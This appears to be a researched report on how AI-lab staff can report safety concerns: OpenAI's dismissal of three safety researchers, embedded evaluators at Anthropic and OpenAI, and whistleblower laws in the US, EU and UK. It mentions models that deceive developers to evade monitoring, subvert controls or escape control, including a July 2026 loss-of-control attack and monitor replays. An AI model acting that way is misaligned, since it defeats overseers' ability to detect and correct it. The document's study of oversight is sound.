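Months before the July 2026 attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) says that the New York Times reported this exchange and that members of Congress cited it in a letter to Altman. The account is second-hand, and the executives may remember the conversation differently.

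OpenAI's later work suggests that the employees had identified a real weakness. On 29 October the company said it had replayed the records of the attack through its new monitors, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. The engineers who built them already knew what the attack looked like, so the test overstates how well the monitors would have worked. But even a cruder monitor might have given OpenAI several hours to intervene.

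None of the shared commitments of 2023 and 2024 set a clear standard for monitoring models during internal tests, so the two employees could warn of a risk but not point to a breach. Judging by the executives' reported answer, such a standard might have helped. A manager who fears losing time to rivals has a reason to reject a sound warning, and that reason would be weaker if the standard also bound the rivals.

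The warning had more effect after the attack than before it. When OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar of Texas on 31 August, it did not mention the warning, and the lawmakers pointed out the omission. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the case goes forward, the state could demand internal records, and a written warning to executives would be among the most useful.

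### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The researchers OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had not accused the company of breaking a promise. Two had been working with outsiders on safety, one on a new shared commitment and the other on the investigation of the attack.

The commitment was to avoid designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. A developer that did this alone might fall behind its rivals. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, drafted a proposal for companies to do it together. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. The Wall Street Journal reports that Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

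Greenblatt also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had agreed to let METR conduct a limited inquiry after some disagreement over its scope. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI then named Korbak to the team working with METR, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni and Korbak therefore both had work reasons to talk to the same outsider.

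On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company opened an investigation into the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.

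In late September, OpenAI's security team asked all three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, on 1 October, the company called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

OpenAI said in a statement that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported on 9 October. The company told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's report, carried as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokeswoman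 told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of the article and say it harmed their own work on an agreement between companies. Korbak says he followed OpenAI's existing policies while the company was still writing new ones for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and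 removed sensitive details from anything he shared. Greenblatt also denies passing confidential information to The Information.

In a separate case, Wang says OpenAI failed to disconnect her access to the executive's inbox, then dismissed her for repeatedly opening email from it. She had needed the access for recruiting, and says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

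The public evidence is not enough to settle these disputes. OpenAI has published no details, though employers are often cautious about discussing former staff. The researchers have an interest in their own version, and the messages that might have cleared them or proved OpenAI right may no longer exist. Korbak says that disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, which is believable, but someone hiding a leak would use them too. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI had seldom enforced.

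Koch and his co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly sharing it. OpenAI could fairly answer that it promised access only to certain evaluators, on agreed terms, and did not let every employee decide what those evaluators should see. But that distinction protects staff only if they know the terms, and the researchers say nobody had finished writing them.

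### The questions to OpenAI

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. Constantin reports the main requests.

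OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Members of Congress cannot compel one by letter, as they could with a subpoena. A detailed answer would also have been risky for the company, because it would have committed OpenAI to a version of events that the researchers could contest in court. (Whether the dismissals were unlawful retaliation is a separate matter.)

### Earlier disputes

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. In an interview that June, he said he had received a formal warning for sending some board members a memo that described the company's security as far too weak to stop foreign spies. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI said his security concerns had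 not led to his dismissal.

The case closely resembles Balesni's. Each man had gone to the board, had sent outside researchers a document he believed he had cleared of sensitive material, and lost his job over confidentiality. But safety staff are more likely than others to consult outside experts, and so more likely to break a confidentiality rule by accident. This pattern could therefore arise even if OpenAI applied its rules evenly.

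In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had worked on product safety policy and had opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. The dismissal did not involve confidential information.

In all these cases the employee had criticised OpenAI before losing their job, and the company gave another reason. A colleague deciding whether to report something cannot tell which reason was the real one, and that uncertainty could discourage reports even if OpenAI's stated reasons were all true. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang as writing that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

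### What an embedded evaluator changes

The tester whose colleague cuts the attempts on a dangerous task from ten to one would probably have to hand over the test log to convince a journalist. An evaluator inside the company could check the log without relying on her word and publish the finding without mentioning her.

Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

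Employees still cannot share model architecture with METR, which matters for a promise about readable reasoning. An employee who learned that Anthropic was training an opaque model could not show METR the design. METR might still detect the result by testing whether the finished model's written reasoning predicts what it does. But it would probably find out only after the company had paid for the training and had a strong reason to use the model.

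METR's first results from inside Anthropic came from a separate assessment that began before the agreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people there from 12 August to 29 October, and they interviewed about fifteen staff. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

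METR also checked Anthropic's interpretation of its own policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Passing a threshold is not in itself a breach, but a company that fails to recognise that it has passed one may not take the precautions it promised for that point. METR could raise the question only because it had seen data that Anthropic does not publish.

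METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster.

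His argument is reasonable, but it has an awkward consequence for shared commitments. Anthropic most wants to withhold the evidence from the developers with the strongest interest in whether it keeps its promises. Those developers have to trust METR's judgement instead. METR is unusually well placed to earn that trust because it also works inside OpenAI. An evaluator with wide access to both companies could tell each that the other was keeping a promise, without revealing how either trains its models.

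### OpenAI's narrower terms

METR's access to OpenAI is still limited. In October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Under the November agreements, METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR had proposed a broader survey that would have included internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

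Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed published terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect such attempts from the models' reasoning.

Suppose the tester in the earlier example works at OpenAI. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest names. If the tester is not authorised and approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, according to an NPR report carried by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.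 If the tester is authorised, a formal conversation goes on record.

Even then, under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. This protects the company from rumours, since an employee may be mistaken about what she saw. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least learn that information is missing.

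| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of team | Six | Six, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Which staff may talk | The company encourages staff to share information | Those OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can ask for more |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
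| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Independent reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |

The difference in subject may matter most for broken promises. Mowshowitz observes that none of OpenAI's four November assessments tests whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. If a tester told Apollo about a skipped test, the report would fall outside Apollo's agreed task unless the test concerned subversion.

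Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

By early December Apollo itself was objecting. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Until one does, it is hard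 to tell whether OpenAI is seriously restricting the assessment or the two are in the first weeks of a hard negotiation. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Evaluators also have a reason to avoid displeasing the companies they review. Reuters points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A company could decline to renew the access of a reviewer it disliked. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred researchers and others, asks developers to give evaluators full editorial control and never to make payment depend on the findings. It also asks that evaluators be free to report where their conclusions differ from those of the company's employees. That would help a worker whose managers had overruled her, because her disagreement could become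 public without a leak.

### Will staff speak candidly?

Interviews with employees are among the best sources an evaluator has. METR used them in its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report and in this autumn's assessment, and Von Arx argues that staff show evaluators their blind spots. METR requested private interviews on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced the agreement, and Reuters did not report whether Anthropic had granted the request.

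Privacy matters more after the dismissals. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He is an interested party and was passing on what friends had told him, but the incentives make his account believable. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested equity and thinks there is a 3% chance that a frank conversation with an evaluator will get her fired. Her expected loss from the conversation is $60,000, and her only gain is a clearer conscience.

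Staff have continued to speak out, as Robinson's essay and November's anonymous warnings show, but neither gave rivals evidence they could check. If the dismissals made employees more wary of evaluators than of journalists, OpenAI may have discouraged disclosures to evaluators, which are safer for its secrets and more useful as proof.

The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI's research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. The November terms make some things clearer. Employees on Apollo's list have written permission to talk, which should make it harder to dismiss them for using an unsanctioned channel. For everyone else, any serious conversation with Apollo's researchers has to begin with a notice to OpenAI, which gives them a clear reason to stay away.

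Evaluators could make it harder for managers to identify a source by interviewing whole teams on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for individuals to come forward. If METR talked privately to all twelve members of a testing team every month, a manager who later read about a shortened test could not tell from a record of those meetings which member had disclosed it.

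## Which laws protect AI staff who report, and to whom may they report?

A tester who speaks privately to an evaluator is safe only until a manager finds out. After that she depends on the law, and its protection varies with where she works, what she reported and whom she told. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most warnings about AI fall outside them. Some states offer broader protection, and California matters most because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters there.

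### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. The Act applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties, including publishing and complying with a safety framework.

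Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so employees may not know whether the Act covers their employer. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, found in January 2026 that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the Act's computing threshold. The true number is almost certainly higher.

The Act gives its widest protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

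- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is injured or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

LawAI expects that a court may have to decide how broadly to read this definition. A broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow one includes only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. An employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities should qualify under either reading, but one who schedules computing jobs probably does not, even if she is the first to notice a hidden training run. The text doesn't mention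 former employees.

A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53's rules for developers. The employee may also report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

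The definition leaves out some very large harms. LawAI points out that it excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage it does, and a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or the breach is real, but she does not have to be right. She may report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

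Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. This would make it hard for a manager to bury a complaint, although the board could still choose not to act on it.

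An employee may use this channel if she believes her report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause. LawAI notes that someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

### Contracts, proof and remedies

SB 53 bars developers from adopting or enforcing any rule or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have broken this rule if the company had used them to stop such an employee from making a protected report to the Attorney General. The ban covers only protected reports, so SB 53 would not invalidate a departing researcher's promise not to criticise the company in a newspaper. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, through permanent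 workplace notices or in writing every year.

If a case reaches court, the employee first has to show by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. For example, if a company dismissed a tester a week after she complained to the Attorney General, and gave as its reason that she had copied a file to her own laptop, the timing would help her meet the first test. The company would then probably need to show that it dismisses other people for copying files.

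She can also ask a judge to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from reporting, and the order stays in force during an appeal. A researcher whose equity is still vesting might value such an order more than a payment several years later. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

It is less clear what else she could recover. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the Act for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and a proper time limit for suing, and predicts expensive litigation over these gaps. LawAI thinks an employee who wins her case would be entitled to damages, because SB 53 extends the remedies already in California's labour code. Damages are least certain for someone who reported a danger that broke no law, since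 the older remedies mostly protect people who report violations.

According to LawAI, the state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A large developer that breaks the Act's transparency rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General can sue for it.

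Officials may also be unable to act on a report. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. In such a case, SB 53 would protect the employee from retaliation but would not reduce the danger she had reported.

### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted protection to covered employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An expert group that Newsom had convened had recommended protecting all employees and contractors. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have protected them.

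Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the newspaper that the narrower definition threatened accountability in a barely regulated industry. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said staff would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies, and that he took seriously developers' desire to protect their trade secrets. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a bold step because it protects staff who report practices that may not be illegal. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

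The Act protects reports only to managers, certain colleagues and public officials, and it exempts these reports from California's public records law. A contractor who told the Attorney General about a dangerous model would therefore be unlikely to reveal a trade secret to a rival, which weakens Gandhi's argument. Excluding contractors also leaves a practical gap, because developers often hire them to red-team models. LawAI notes that the Act does not protect outside evaluation organisations from retaliation either.

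The Act lets covered employees report a danger that lies entirely in the future, or a breach of the Act that has hurt no one. The San Francisco Public Press therefore went too far in reporting that the Act protects staff only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines who counts as a covered employee, not what the employee may report. The newspaper also read a clause about lost equity as limiting what a whistleblower could recover. The clause more naturally means that a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion of damage.

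Rosenberg's complaint about the threshold is harder to answer. The July attack on Hugging Face was a type of incident the Act names, but state officials said it fell short of the threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). To claim protection for warning of a danger, the two OpenAI employees who had told executives about weak monitoring would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. They probably could not have shown that, even though their warning was sound.

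### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, but neither change it proposed concerned whistleblowers. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes to the law.

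A legal duty to monitor would still help staff, because an employee who found monitoring switched off could report a breach without having to estimate how many people might die.

The request came too late for 2026. California's legislative session ended ten days later, on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*), and no amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed in that time. Newsom signed two related bills in September. They create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

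### California's general whistleblower law

Staff not covered by SB 53 can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, the section protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She may tell any government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation. She may also testify before a public body holding an inquiry.

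SB 53 made this older section much more useful to AI staff because it put new legal duties on developers. SB 53 doesn't protect the scheduler if she warns of a catastrophe, but the older section protects her if she reports that her company has misled the public about its safety framework or failed to report a critical incident, since both are now violations. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not "covered".

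Section 1102.5 sets the same burden of proof as SB 53, and its remedies can include getting the job back. It also protects employees whose relatives have reported, according to *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice to staff from California State University, San Bernardino. LawAI lists the lack of family protection as a weakness of SB 53, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 fills this gap only when the relative reported a violation of law.

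The Attorney General runs a hotline for such reports and refers callers to the right agency. Covered employees may also use it for SB 53 reports. Independent contractors generally cannot rely on section 1102.5, although LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that he is really an employee.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the act relies on the state's existing labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader than SB 53 because it covers former employees and many independent contractors, and protects reports of any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or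 safety", with no minimum number of deaths. According to LawAI, a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough.

New York has an extra requirement: an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step in some circumstances, for example if she reasonably fears that the employer would destroy evidence or if the danger is imminent. If she wins a retaliation case, she can get her job back with lost pay, and punitive damages if the retaliation was malicious.

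Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, even if it involves no violation of law.

### The EU and the UK

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members and people who help a whistleblower, and no contract can waive their rights under it. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Someone who suspects such a breach may report it inside the company or go straight to the authorities. They may also go public if the authorities fail to take appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Once they show that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm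 was unconnected to the report.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Engineers in San Francisco can use it, because the AI Act applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe. Their main protection would be anonymity, because they would have trouble relying on the directive in an American court and section 1102.5 covers only violations of American law.

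British law covers staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are disclosing, in the public interest, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. They can tell their employer or an official on a government list of "prescribed persons". Under stricter conditions they can tell the press, for instance if they have already raised the matter with their employer or reasonably fear a cover-up. An agreement is void to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure, and a tribunal can award unlimited compensation. Britain has no general regulator for frontier AI, so a worker at DeepMind may struggle to find an official with the power to deal with a skipped safety test.

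### The Securities and Exchange Commission

Of these programmes, only the SEC's pays whistleblowers. Anyone whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The information must concern a possible violation of securities law, such as lying to investors about safety. An employee who reports to the SEC and then suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and twice her lost pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that only people who had reported to the SEC before the retaliation can use this remedy, so complaining only to a manager is not enough.

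The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI was also private when whistleblowers complained to the SEC about its contracts in 2024.

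### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would create the first federal protection specifically for AI staff. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover reports of security weaknesses that could allow theft of AI technology, violations of federal law in developing or using AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far. The bill would protect employees who reasonably believed there was a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

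National security may be the most useful part of that list for an engineer who foresees an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because a break-in at a software company might not threaten anyone's health or safety, even in New York's broad sense.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

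The amendment that Grassley and Coons proposed to the defence bill contains almost the same protections as the original whistleblower bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, though Legal 500 reads the original bill as already covering them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push to add limits on AI chip exports to the defence bill after a scandal at Nvidia. In early December lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill, and it was not clear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive.

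If it does not, S. 1792 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley, a Republican, will no longer chair the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill has supporters in both parties, so the change in control may only delay it.

Another federal proposal could weaken the protections staff already have. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It has its own whistleblower protections, but if it displaced SB 53's rules for developers, California staff could no longer report violations of those rules under section 1102.5, because the rules would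 no longer apply.

Politico reported in November that Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Neither proposal had become law by the start of December.

President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" ones (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order cannot repeal SB 53 by itself, so the administration would have to persuade a court to block the law.

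### Use so far

Very little is known about how often AI staff use these channels. Starting in January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly report on disclosures by covered employees. The reports will contain only anonymised totals, so readers may learn how many people reported but not which companies they worked for.

The clearest known use of a legal reporting channel is the 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, and no public penalty has followed. Of the eleven main disclosures since 2024, it was the only one that began as a report to a regulator. Most of the others reached the public through journalists, open letters or social media, and SB 53 does not protect staff who disclose in those ways.

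The table compares the laws in force with Grassley's bill.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Court order, legal fees, probably damages |
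| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of federal, state or local law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate, public inquiries | Reinstatement, damages; penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Usually the employer first, then public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
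| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Government agencies, supervisors | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, board members, helpers | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Employer or authorities; the public under conditions | Set by each country; employer must disprove retaliation |
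| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including many contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employer, prescribed persons; the press under conditions | Uncapped compensation |
| SEC programme | Anyone may report; employees can sue over retaliation | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC | 10–30% of penalties; reinstatement, double lost pay |
| S. 1792 (not yet law) | Current and former employees, probably contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, substantial and specific dangers | Managers and federal authorities | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages |

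## Can staff lawfully report a broken voluntary commitment?

Most whistleblower laws protect workers who report that an employer broke the law, but breaking a voluntary commitment is often legal. More than fifty federal statutes include whistleblower protections, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but Congress has not yet passed such protections for AI.

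*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose safety test shows that its new model can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from rivals, the company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. At the time, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal, and doubted that an employee dismissed after reporting this to a government agency could challenge the dismissal.

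California's SB 53, passed a few months later, only partly changes that answer. The damage in the example is far below the Act's $1 billion threshold, so a false statement about it would not count as a false statement about catastrophic risk. But the company would violate the Act if its published safety framework had promised stronger safeguards for such a model.

Besides firing an employee who reports, the company could sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret. In rare cases, prosecutors could charge her with theft. A law that protects her job doesn't necessarily protect her from a lawsuit.

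### When a broken promise breaks the law

The most useful route for reporting a broken voluntary commitment is through the developer's safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the developer can be fined for not following it. Once a commitment is in the framework, any employee in California can report a breach of it as a violation of law, under either SB 53 or section 1102.5.

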